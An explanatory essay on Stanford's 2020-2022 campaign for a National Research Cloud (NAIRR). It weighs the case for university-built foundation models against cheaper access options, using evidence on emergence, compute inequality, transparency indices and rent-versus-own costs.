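# Stanford's case for public computing power so that universities can build foundation models

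## What did Stanford propose, and who argued for what?

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups at Stanford University urged the US government to fund national-scale computing and open it to university researchers. They thought AI research had come to need more processing power and data than universities could get, which left a handful of companies to decide which large models would exist and who could examine them. Stanford called the service the National Research Cloud. Congress preferred the name National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the later federal programme uses.

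Two Stanford bodies made most of the argument. The Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) researches AI and advises policymakers on it. Its co-directors in 2020 were John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a newer initiative within HAI, grew out of an informal group of students, faculty and researchers who came together in March 2021.

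### Foundation models and compute

The term "foundation model" comes from CRFM. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) used it for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Their examples included Google's language model BERT and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and other people build particular applications on top of it.

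Training is the stage that produces the model. A developer gathers a very large body of text, images or other data and trains the model on a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a hidden word from the words around it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions are slightly better. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while its predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion. The developer chooses the data, the model's design and the task, and pays for all the computing.

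Adapting a model starts from parameters that somebody else has already paid to train. The usual method, fine-tuning, continues the training for a while on examples of one task, such as summarising documents, and normally costs far less than the original run. Querying, in which a user sends a request without changing the parameters, is cheaper still. GPT-3 could be adapted to a task just by describing it in the request, an ability that nobody had trained it for or expected. But someone who can only query a model learns nothing directly about its training data and cannot change its design. Most researchers were in that position with GPT-3, because OpenAI kept the parameters private and let a limited pool of outsiders send requests. BERT was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters.

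A grant of computing power, or compute, can therefore support very different kinds of research, and an amount that is ample for fine-tuning may be far too small for training. Compute is the processing power that people use to train or run AI models, mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. Research computing centres usually ration it in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

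Those totals had been climbing steeply. In *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, a post for the Washington think tank CSIS, William Crumpler cited an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. At the pace of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, it would have grown about sevenfold. Cloud computing was getting cheaper over the same years, but Crumpler thought this made little difference because demand was growing much faster.

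### The March 2020 call

Etchemendy and Li made their public appeal on 28 March 2020 in a short post, Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), which HAI has since retitled to match Congress's name for the idea. They began by noting that federal money for university research had led to the laser, gene sequencing, the internet and GPS. AI had come out of the same arrangement, with companies developing what universities had started. They believed this arrangement was now in danger because academics lacked both compute and large, meaningful datasets.

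Their one example of computing costs was Meena, a chatbot Google had announced earlier that year. Google had spent nearly $1.5 million on processing to train it, and they wrote that most corporations could not afford that much for a single research project, let alone academics. They also observed that industry or government controlled most large collections of data.

Stanford proposed a government-led task force, drawn from academia, government and industry, to establish a public computing cloud. The cloud would give academics affordable high-end computing, secure access to large government datasets, and expert help in using both. Medical researchers could study Medicare and Veterans Administration records, with privacy protections, and forecasters could use government weather data to predict storms and crop yields. A few days later, in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource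 for AI research*, Etchemendy argued that access was unequal, saying the research was simply impossible "if you're at a college in a state like Kansas."

The post is an appeal rather than a study. It gives only one price and does not estimate how much compute academics lacked or what the cloud would cost. Etchemendy and Li blamed both industry and government for not sharing data, but they promised only government datasets. The Washington Times (2020) missed this and reported that the cloud would open Big Tech's data to academics. Google would not say whether it would contribute its records of phone users' movements, and nothing in the March call would have required it to.

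Some months later, in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, an essay on her hopes for 2021, Li wrote that the cloud would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year over 10 years. She also gave a larger example of the computing that universities lacked. By one analysis, GPT-3 might have used $5 million to $10 million of compute, and no US university had ready access to computing on that scale. She hoped that the cloud's compute and data would also keep faculty and students from leaving for industry.

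Li did not break down this tenfold range. Even at the bottom of it, one GPT-3 run at her higher estimate would have used only 1% of a year's budget. The budget therefore makes much more sense for a general research service for the whole country than for training a few models of the size then current. It is also separate from a proposal she and Etchemendy made in 2019, which VentureBeat reported as $12 billion a year for a decade across all federal investment in AI.

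### From a letter to a law

HAI had started the campaign in 2019 by collecting signatures from the presidents and provosts of 22 universities, including Stanford, for a joint letter to the president and Congress. Sources disagree about what happened to the letter. Etchemendy and Li wrote in March 2020 that they had decided to hold off on issuing it because university leaders were busy with the pandemic. But Ho, King and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a white paper commissioned by HAI, that HAI published it as an open letter that same month, citing a page on HAI's website. Crumpler wrote as if the letter had already been submitted. VentureBeat reported that it went to President Trump and Congress in 2019.

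The letter's text did become public, and Martin (2022), in *Stanford University Asks Govt to Create Joint Research Cloud*, quoted its demand for "substantially more computational, data and human resources" and its plan for a build-up over five years. (The date on that article is probably wrong, since it presents a letter to President Trump as news.) Another trade summary, Potomac Officers Club's *Stanford Proposes Creation of National AI Research Cloud*, described the signatories as officers of 22 "unnamed" universities. HAI may have posted the text on its website in the spring of 2020 and postponed delivering a signed copy, which would fit most of this evidence. It is unclear whether a signed copy ever reached the White House.

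In June 2020, Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich and Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the bipartisan National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in both chambers of Congress. According to MeriTalk, Portman argued for the bill mainly by pointing to China, which he thought was determined to overtake the United States in AI. On 30 June, nine universities endorsed the bill, including Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Ohio State.

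The companies whose dominance the cloud was supposed to offset also supported it. Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* (2020) listed Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM and the chipmaker NVIDIA as supporters, and Eshoo's office also counted OpenAI, Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI, according to the Potomac Officers Club. Jeff Dean of Google said the resource would give academics the cloud computing "necessary for experiments at scale". Google could sell them that computing, because the platform would probably run on commercial clouds. Data Center Dynamics' *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative* noted this and said the task force would decide how to pay the providers.

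Stanford also had an interest in the outcome, and Ho and colleagues were open about it. The university lobbied for the bill. Russell Wald, HAI's policy director and one of the white paper's four principal authors, lobbied Congress and built the coalition behind the bill. HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which supported the bill. These interests make the list of more than 20 endorsements weaker evidence for the argument about academic compute than it may appear, though they don't make the argument wrong.

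The House Armed Services Committee adopted the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which became law in January 2021. Congress defined the resource as a system that gives researchers and students access to compute and to publicly available government and non-government datasets ready for AI work. The Act set up a task force to study such a system and plan how to build it, as Etchemendy and Li had asked. It left funding for the cloud itself to a later Congress.

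HAI seems to have "significantly advanced the concept", as the office of Senator Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, later wrote (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*). Ho and colleagues went further and credited HAI with originating the proposal, in partnership with 21 other universities. HAI now more cautiously describes Li and Etchemendy as "one of the first" to call for it (Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*). Computing researchers also reached Congress through the Computing Community Consortium (2021), a body that speaks for the field. The Consortium had brought together more than 100 researchers in 2018 and 2019, in workshops that Li helped to organise, to write a 20-year plan for AI research. It and its parent association gave lawmakers significant input on the wider AI legislation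 of 2020.

The White House named the task force's 12 members on 10 June 2021. Lynne Parker of the White House science office and Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation were to chair it (White House, *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, 2021). Government, academia and private organisations had equal numbers of seats. The members included Andrew Moore of Google and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas (GovConWire, *White House Forms National AI Research Resource Task Force*), as well as Li. In an op-ed in The Hill on her appointment, *America's global leadership in human-centered AI can't come from industry alone*, Li described herself as a major supporter of the law that had created the task force and already called the National Research Cloud "a good and necessary start". The task force was to send Congress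 an interim report in May 2022 and a final one that November.

### Who argued for what

Stanford's proposals did not begin as a campaign for university-built foundation models. No single Stanford text makes the whole case for public computing power so that universities can build these models, and people who attribute that case to "Stanford" are combining several documents by different authors.

The March 2020 call is about AI research in general. It predates the term "foundation model" by more than a year, and Etchemendy and Li used "basic and foundational research" to mean ordinary basic science. The Meena example shows that they were thinking about the training of large models, but they promised access to computing and data for academics of all kinds. They did not propose that a university train a rival to Meena, or explain what the public would gain if one did.

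In an August 2021 CRFM report, Bommasani and colleagues argued that academics need to build foundation models as well as study the ones that companies release, and that public infrastructure could help them do it. Only four sentences in the report's some 160 pages discuss public funding. In them, Bommasani and colleagues called government investment "one way to close the resource gap", cited the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents, and described the National Research Cloud as a step in that direction. They then discussed another option, in which volunteers would lend their own machines.

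More than 100 people wrote the report, and according to a note, not all of them hold all its views. The argument appears in the introduction, outside the 26 sections that list their own authors. It is reasonable to connect it with Percy Liang, who conceived the report's framing and structure, and Rishi Bommasani, who led the writing with him. Etchemendy, Li and Daniel Ho are also co-authors, but that alone does not show that any of them wanted the cloud chiefly for building foundation models.

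Ho wrote the October 2021 white paper, a design study for the cloud, with Jennifer King, Wald and Christopher Wan. It grew out of a Stanford Law School course in which Li gave a guest lecture. Several students who worked on the study, including Simran Arora, Neel Guha and Frieda Rong, also co-wrote the CRFM report, so the two groups knew of each other's work, though they were answering different questions. King and Wald continued the practical work in July 2022, when Stanford HAI (2022) sent comments on the interim report to the task force, of which Li was a member.

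## Why build foundation models in universities instead of studying those that companies release?

CRFM's case for building these models in universities takes up about three pages of its 2021 report. Bommasani and colleagues worried that companies were already deploying foundation models that nobody understood well, while researchers could not agree on when a model was safe to release. They wanted academics to have a hand in shaping the technology while its norms were still unsettled. They did not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to roughly this:

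1. Companies do almost all the building. The main exception in 2021 was the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.
2. The models raise social, legal and political questions as well as technical ones, and universities have computer scientists, economists, ethicists and legal scholars under one roof.
3. Commercial incentives neglect some public goods. Drug companies have little reason to develop malaria treatments, because the people who need them can't pay. Technology companies likewise have little reason to build for poor and marginalised people.
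4. Ethical design has to enter during development. By the time anyone audits a finished model, its developer has already settled the architecture and decided how to deploy it.
5. Most researchers have lost access to training. Even when they can download a model such as BERT, they lack the money and engineers to train one themselves.

Therefore academics need to be able to build foundation models, and somebody has to pay for the computing.

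The case for building models in universities depends mostly on the claim about timing. If auditing finished models were enough, university ethicists and lawyers could study whatever companies released, and universities would need access to models more than a training budget.

### The cheaper routes

Bommasani and colleagues considered several alternatives to a large public investment, including training small models and extrapolating to larger ones. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regularities by which a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls smoothly as the parameters, data and compute grow. A university can therefore learn a lot from small models when larger ones do the same things more accurately. But some abilities, such as GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a description in the request, had appeared only in sufficiently large models, so a researcher with a small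 model could not even ask the right questions about these abilities.

Researchers could also study models that companies had already released. Many language researchers were doing this with BERT, and it worked well for finding defects such as bias, but it might not show them which architecture or training objective would have prevented the bias. Bommasani and colleagues also thought it unhealthy that so much research relied on one "somewhat arbitrary" model. Better foundation models might have to be quite different from existing ones, and finding out would take intense large-scale experimentation.

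Community projects such as EleutherAI and BigScience were trying to train large open models, but the report predicted that the gap with industry would stay large or grow. It also predicted that even startups would struggle to compete with the biggest technology companies. The prediction about startups now looks wrong. By 2025 OpenAI was the most valuable private company in the world, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025).

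Volunteer computing had worked for simulating proteins in the Folding@home project. Training a foundation model is harder to spread across volunteers' computers, because the machines must keep exchanging large amounts of data over slow home connections. Bommasani and colleagues left this technical problem open and treated volunteer computing as a complement to public infrastructure.

The Stanford researchers cite the Hubble telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents for public infrastructure. Both led to discoveries that scientists could not have made without heavy spending. The comparison works for experiments that no company will run or publish. It works less well for the models themselves, because several companies were training foundation models and some were giving them away, while no company was launching a rival to Hubble. The comparison therefore supports public spending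 on training only where researchers can't learn the same thing from the companies' models.

### Do some abilities appear only at scale?

The objection to small models depends on emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, including Bommasani and Liang, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

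Three other Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, then argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way people scored the models. They started from a simple mathematical model in which the loss on each token (a word, digit or fragment of text) falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, as L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−L(N)), which also changes smoothly. But if a test gives credit only when all K tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly p^K.

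With a five-digit answer, say, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. Raise p to 0.9 and the score leaps to 59%. Over the same range the average number of wrong digits, K(1 − p), falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. (The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged isn't true of real models.)

They tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores improved smoothly instead of jumping suddenly. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both with all-or-nothing credit. They could also create "emergent"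 abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

Stanford HAI's news story about this work, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, had a stronger headline than the evidence allowed. In the paper's limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergent abilities.

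Newer research has reopened the question. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability that a model gives to the correct token. That probability is a continuous measure, so on the mirage account it should have risen smoothly. Overall loss kept falling smoothly during these jumps. By contrast, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a finer-grained scoring method that lets researchers predict from small models how likely a larger one is to solve a particular problem.

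*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even when their architectures differ, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. This helps a university test a new architecture cheaply, but it is less help in finding out what happens when the university changes the data, which is an obvious thing to try if the aim is to remove a bias.

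The CRFM argument doesn't really depend on abilities appearing suddenly. A model that gets 3% of answers right gives a researcher little to study, even if performance improves smoothly with scale. Better measures make small models more useful for forecasting, but a researcher who wants to understand an ability still needs a model that has it. The researcher doesn't need to have trained that model, so emergence is a better argument for access to large models than for training them in universities.

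### Who is short of compute?

The premise that companies build the models has held up well. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies alone built 16 of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, and universities alone built one. These counts end in 2022, but a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, still describes large experiments as limited to a few rich labs and regions.

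Money explains only part of the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out that large training runs need dedicated engineers, while PhD students often work alone or in small teams. They also noted that academics choose more varied topics, many of which need little compute. The largest model of this kind from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, already ran on public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but it used less than 1% as much compute as industry's largest model.

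Most AI researchers who answered a mid-2022 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, however, did not regard compute as their main problem. CSET described the survey as a collaboration with Stanford HAI and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) described the method more fully in *Resource Democratization*. They drew up a list of about 27,000 authors from leading AI journals and conferences and 3,900 people in industry, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

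In CSET's survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and only a fifth would buy compute first. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, though 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. CSET also found that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which counts against Li's hope that a national cloud would keep them in universities.

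Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours, but an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics might be using cheaper, slower chips. The similar totals are therefore compatible with Besiroglu and colleagues' finding that industry-affiliated groups at the NeurIPS conference used hardware five times as powerful.

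The survey is good evidence that giving every AI researcher more compute would not produce a leap in progress, but it is much weaker evidence against the CRFM argument. The responses amount to less than 2% of the names on the list, and they describe projects people chose given the compute they had. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Gelles and colleagues agreed that compute did limit progress on foundation models, and the academics who used the most compute were the most worried about running short.

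Micah Musser, lead author of the 2023 report, argued in The Hill that policy should serve the whole field and "not just [...] a few important but anomalous language models". That was a fair description of the field his team had surveyed. Wan and colleagues cite a figure of 1.2 billion consumer users gained by AI in three years, which makes it harder to call the models anomalous now.

### Would university models serve the public better?

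Some evidence suggests that academics have different incentives from industry researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-academic teams at NeurIPS published their code about 81% of the time and all-industry teams about 49%, although their sample had only 94 papers. They also cited the 2021 critique of large language models by Bender and others, after which one of its Google-employed authors reportedly lost her job. A tenured professor has less to fear from publishing such a paper.

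The malaria comparison is less decisive. It gives a good reason to fund neglected uses of AI, but many of those uses may not need a new foundation model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A local broadcaster in northern New Zealand makes its own speech models for the language, without having to wait for a university with a supercomputer. The case for training a new foundation model is stronger where existing models handle a language or a medical problem badly because their training data barely covered it.

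A step also seems to be missing between building a better model and improving the ones people use. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that "industry ultimately makes concrete decisions about how foundation models will be deployed". Even if a university's ethicists and engineers work together from the start and produce a carefully designed model, companies can ignore it. The design reaches the public only if companies copy it, or if regulators take it as proof that a safer design is feasible and then require one. Bommasani and colleagues called for academia and industry to collaborate, but did not explain why a company would accept a design that cost it money. The same gap weakens their point about having many disciplines in one place, since advice from those disciplines changes a product only if its developer acts on it.

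### Paying for access instead of training

In April 2022 Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed another use for public compute budgets in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*. The NAIRR would run a service through which academics could query and fine-tune large models that others had trained. Researchers could spend their NAIRR allowance there even when a company hosted the model. The service would screen for misuse, and the NAIRR would look for ways to persuade developers to take part, possibly by paying them.

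Their main argument was cost. They estimated that training Google's PaLM model cost $9 million to $17 million, while a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably used less than $100 of compute. For about $9.5 million, the cost of training a model the size of DeepMind's Gopher, the government could give every AI PhD student in the country $500, enough for five such studies. That amount is plenty for sending questions to a model but very little for most other research.

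Anderljung and colleagues expected that getting companies to cooperate would be the hardest part. They predicted that companies would grow less willing to let people download their models. That prediction has turned out only half right. In September 2026, Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, found that the top four models on one widely used index were closed but the next four were open-weight. It estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Academics can therefore get very capable models without the government acting as a broker, though they still need enough GPUs to run them.

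Researchers who study released models can't get a full account of how companies made them. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla checked came with its full data recipe. The kind of access GovAI proposed would not supply one either. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that their service would eventually let researchers inspect a model's inner workings remotely, but a researcher who wanted to change the original training data or objective would still have to train a model. Their proposal is a much cheaper way to do most research on existing models, but it doesn't address CRFM's question about designing better ones.

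### Does auditing need training-scale compute?

An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves mostly needs permission to query it. In 2022, for example, the team behind CRFM's own evaluation project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), ran 30 models from different developers through a common set of tests for accuracy, bias, toxicity and other properties. The team spent about $38,000 on fees for commercial models and used around 19,500 GPU-hours to run open ones. A single graduate student could not easily afford that, but the fees were less than 1% of the $4.6 million that Anderljung and colleagues gave as the cost of training GPT-3 once.

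An auditor needs documents to answer other questions. Since 2023, CRFM researchers and colleagues elsewhere have scored developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including training data, computing, risk tests and access for outside researchers. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
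|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reported that the average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in the last year. Scores fell partly because the index added indicators and made several others stricter, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the compute and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

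The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models, and an auditor can't find out much about any of these even with a large GPU allocation. Downloadable parameters don't solve this problem, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release them and averaged only 30. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. This directly affects projects like HELM, because a model that has seen the test questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested.

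Some audit questions call for training a model. The most direct way to show that part of the training data causes a bias is to retrain the model without that part and compare the results. If a company keeps its dataset secret, nobody outside the company can do this, however many GPUs they have. A university could run the experiment on its own model, with data it had chosen and documented, but the result would apply to a company's model only to the extent that the two models were similar.

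## How would the National Research Cloud work, what would it cost, and who would gain?

A university team needs a large block of computing at once to train its own foundation model. In their October 2021 white paper, Ho and colleagues planned the National Research Cloud mainly to give modest amounts of computing to a very large number of people. Researchers could apply for more, but they did not settle how much of the total to set aside for these larger requests.

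### Who would get access

The cloud would first be open to principal investigators, the faculty members a university authorises to lead research projects. They could come from any field and share their access with students and collaborators. Ho and colleagues decided against limiting the cloud to AI specialists, who often need the most compute, because these specialists are few and tend to work at universities that are already better supplied. They also left out businesses because the United States has over 31 million small ones, and some might set up subsidiaries just to qualify.

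Each principal investigator would get a base allocation without competing for it, and anyone who needed more would submit a proposal for review on its merits. Reviewing every request would be slow and expensive. The National Science Foundation (NSF) already needs nearly 240,000 reviews a year for its grants. The closest model was Compute Canada, a national service with about 16,000 users. It gives all eligible faculty basic access and about 15% of them more through an annual competition. In 2021 it processed about 650 applications in five months with the help of 80 volunteer reviewers.

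In Canada, jobs from users with basic access get no priority in the queue. Compute Canada estimated that in 2018 it met only about 55% of the demand for ordinary processor time. An American cloud open to all faculty could also keep them waiting. The size of the base allocation would largely determine how long users wait and how much the cloud costs, and Ho and colleagues recommended a separate study to determine that size.

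### Government data

Principal investigators could use public and low-risk government data, such as weather records, straight away. They would apply for access to more sensitive data project by project. An official at the agency that owned the data would approve each request, and the researchers would work in a secure online environment. Ho and colleagues modelled these tiers on FedRAMP, the federal security standard for cloud services, which requires 125 safeguards for low-impact data, 325 for moderate-impact data and 421 for high-impact data such as health records.

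This would replace a system in which researchers negotiate with each agency separately and often succeed only if they know somebody there. One university negotiator called it "bureaucratic hot potato". Easier access to government data could bring large benefits. The government used to charge around $600 for each satellite image from its Landsat programme, and by one estimate the images have generated $3 billion to $4 billion a year in benefits since it made them free in 2008 (Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud* (2021)). That is good evidence for opening up government data, but the government made the Landsat images free without a national research cloud.

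Records about people are harder to share. Combining two anonymous datasets can reveal who is in them, and a trained model may leak details of its training data. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the sharing of personal records between agencies, so Ho and colleagues advised against making the cloud a federal agency. They preferred a federally funded research centre at first and a public-private partnership later. (The programme that eventually came of the idea belongs to the NSF, which is a federal agency, as Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes.)

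People who wanted restricted data or extra compute would also have to write an ethics impact statement. Everyone else would face a review only if somebody complained. King told Stanford HAI that the team had limited ethics review because it worried about political appointees deciding which research could go ahead.

The data tiers matter a great deal to economists and medical researchers, but less to a team training a general language model, which would get most of its text from the web.

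### Renting or owning the machines

Ho and colleagues recommended starting with rented computing. The government would expand CloudBank, an NSF programme that gives researchers credits to spend with commercial cloud providers, while running a pilot of publicly owned machines. Renting is quick, and researchers already know the providers' software. A new supercomputer takes about two years to build, not counting the time needed to choose a contractor. But owning is much cheaper if the machines are heavily used, and Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the savings.

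Ho and colleagues used Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, as their example. The 2014 tender documents allowed up to $155 million to build it. Ho and colleagues added about $15 million for one-off engineering, another $15 million for five years of maintenance, and interest, for a total of about $192 million. They then priced 3,456 Amazon servers with the same total number of V100s, using Amazon's cheapest published plan minus a 10% discount that one major university had negotiated.

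Under constant use, Amazon would cost about $1.44 billion over five years, 7.5 times as much as Summit's $192 million. That is $1.19 per GPU-hour, against 16 cents for Summit. Amazon's price before the discount would be about $1.6 billion, and the government would need 88% off that price to break even.

Under fluctuating use, Amazon would cost only 2.8 times as much, because a customer can stop paying for servers it doesn't need. Ho and colleagues assumed the rented servers would run at full capacity for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week. They said this was based on GPUs being idle 30% of the time, but a 42-hour week leaves them idle 75% of the time. A national machine with a long queue would be far busier, so the realistic ratio on their figures is probably well above 2.8.

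A bigger problem in the other direction is that the $192 million excludes most of the cost of running Summit. Ho and colleagues acknowledged they could not find good estimates for electricity and cooling, but reported that Oak Ridge's computing facility had requested $225 million to operate all its systems in 2021, including power, space and staff. Adding that whole sum every year for five years raises the cost of owning to $1.317 billion and lowers the ratio under constant use from 7.5 to about 1.1.

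This is an upper bound, since the budget also covers Oak Ridge's other systems, and people using rented servers need support staff too. The result depends heavily on how much of the budget one counts:

| Share of Oak Ridge's budget counted | Five-year cost of owning | Renting under constant use | Renting under fluctuating use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $192 million | 7.5 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
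| A quarter | $473 million | 3.0 times | 1.1 times |
| Half | $755 million | 1.9 times | 0.7 times |
| All | $1,317 million | 1.1 times | 0.4 times |

Owning a busy machine is cheaper than renting in every row, but owning one with the light workload that Ho and colleagues assumed is cheaper only if it costs less than about $70 million a year to run.

The university studies they cited are better evidence than the Summit calculation because some of them count running costs. Purdue University included power but left out staff, reasoning that it would need them either way. It found that Amazon would cost 2.7 times as much as its own cluster, and Google 5.5 times. Virginia Tech included electricity, facilities and administration, and put its own system at $15.5 million over five years against $136.3 million for Amazon, nearly nine times as much. Ho and his co-authors summed up this research in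 an op-ed for The Hill, *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, writing that commercial services can cost universities three to eight times as much. That seems a fair summary for clusters that stay busy.

### Many small shares or a few large models?

GPT-3 shows what a machine of this size could do for a team that wanted to build a foundation model. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. If each V100 manages 28 trillion FLOP a second in practice, which is an assumption, then:

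- one run takes 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (28 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, or about 3.1 million GPU-hours;
- spread over 27,648 GPUs, that is about 113 hours, or 4.7 days of the whole machine.

Suppose the cloud shared the same machine equally among full-time faculty. Ho and colleagues cited 2013 figures of just over 200,000 academic researchers, of whom just under 60,000 were not full-time faculty, which leaves about 140,000 people. The machine supplies about 242 million GPU-hours a year, so each person would get about 1,730. One GPT-3 training run would use the yearly shares of about 1,800 people.

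A share of 1,730 GPU-hours is enough to run one GPU for 33 hours a week for a year. Kaggle, an online community that Google owns, was already giving its users 30 free hours a week, though perhaps on slower chips. A faculty member could use one share to fine-tune a small model. The CRFM team that tested 30 language models in 2022 would have needed about 11 people's shares just to test the open ones.

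Most faculty would never use the cloud. If only one in ten did, each would get 17,300 GPU-hours, and training GPT-3 would take about 180 of their shares. The whole machine could do nearly 78 such runs a year, so the cloud could reserve a tenth of its capacity, train seven models of that size, and cut everyone else's share by only a tenth. At 2020 model sizes, a Summit-sized cloud could have offered broad access and still trained some foundation models if someone had decided to reserve the time.

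Training gets much harder as models grow. A run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would occupy the whole machine for about 469 days. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown a hundredfold in under two years, about the time it takes to build a supercomputer. The large-scale experiments that Bommasani and colleagues wanted would also take many runs, some of which would fail.

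More money would help to a limited extent. The low end of Li's budget, $1 billion a year, would rent the equivalent of about three and a half Summit supercomputers at the white paper's price for Amazon. That could give each of the 140,000 faculty about 6,000 GPU-hours a year. Alternatively, it could pay for about 270 training runs the size of GPT-3's, or fewer than three runs a hundred times that size.

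The two levels of access would probably benefit different universities as well. Ho and colleagues worried about inequality within academia because large technology companies and the top 50 universities were publishing five times as many papers per AI conference as universities ranked between 200 and 500. The base allocation would help researchers at lower-ranked universities most. A team that wanted to build a foundation model would have to win the competition, which would probably favour well-staffed departments with experience of large training runs. Reviewers would need to believe that one model was worth more than the work hundreds of other researchers could do with the same machine.

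### Would the cloud companies gain the most?

The strongest criticism came from AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology. In comments to the federal task force planning the resource, they urged it to recommend against shared research infrastructure altogether. They believed that for years to come the government could only license this infrastructure from the large technology companies. Because those companies supply the chips, software and tools that researchers use, the institutes argued, public money would make academic AI even more dependent on them and make them harder to regulate. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

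As evidence, the two institutes quoted Etchemendy. He had told the magazine Science that building something like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake", because it would be obsolete within a few years, while commercial providers spend massive amounts to stay up to date. About ten months later, a white paper that his own institute had commissioned recommended a pilot of publicly owned machines.

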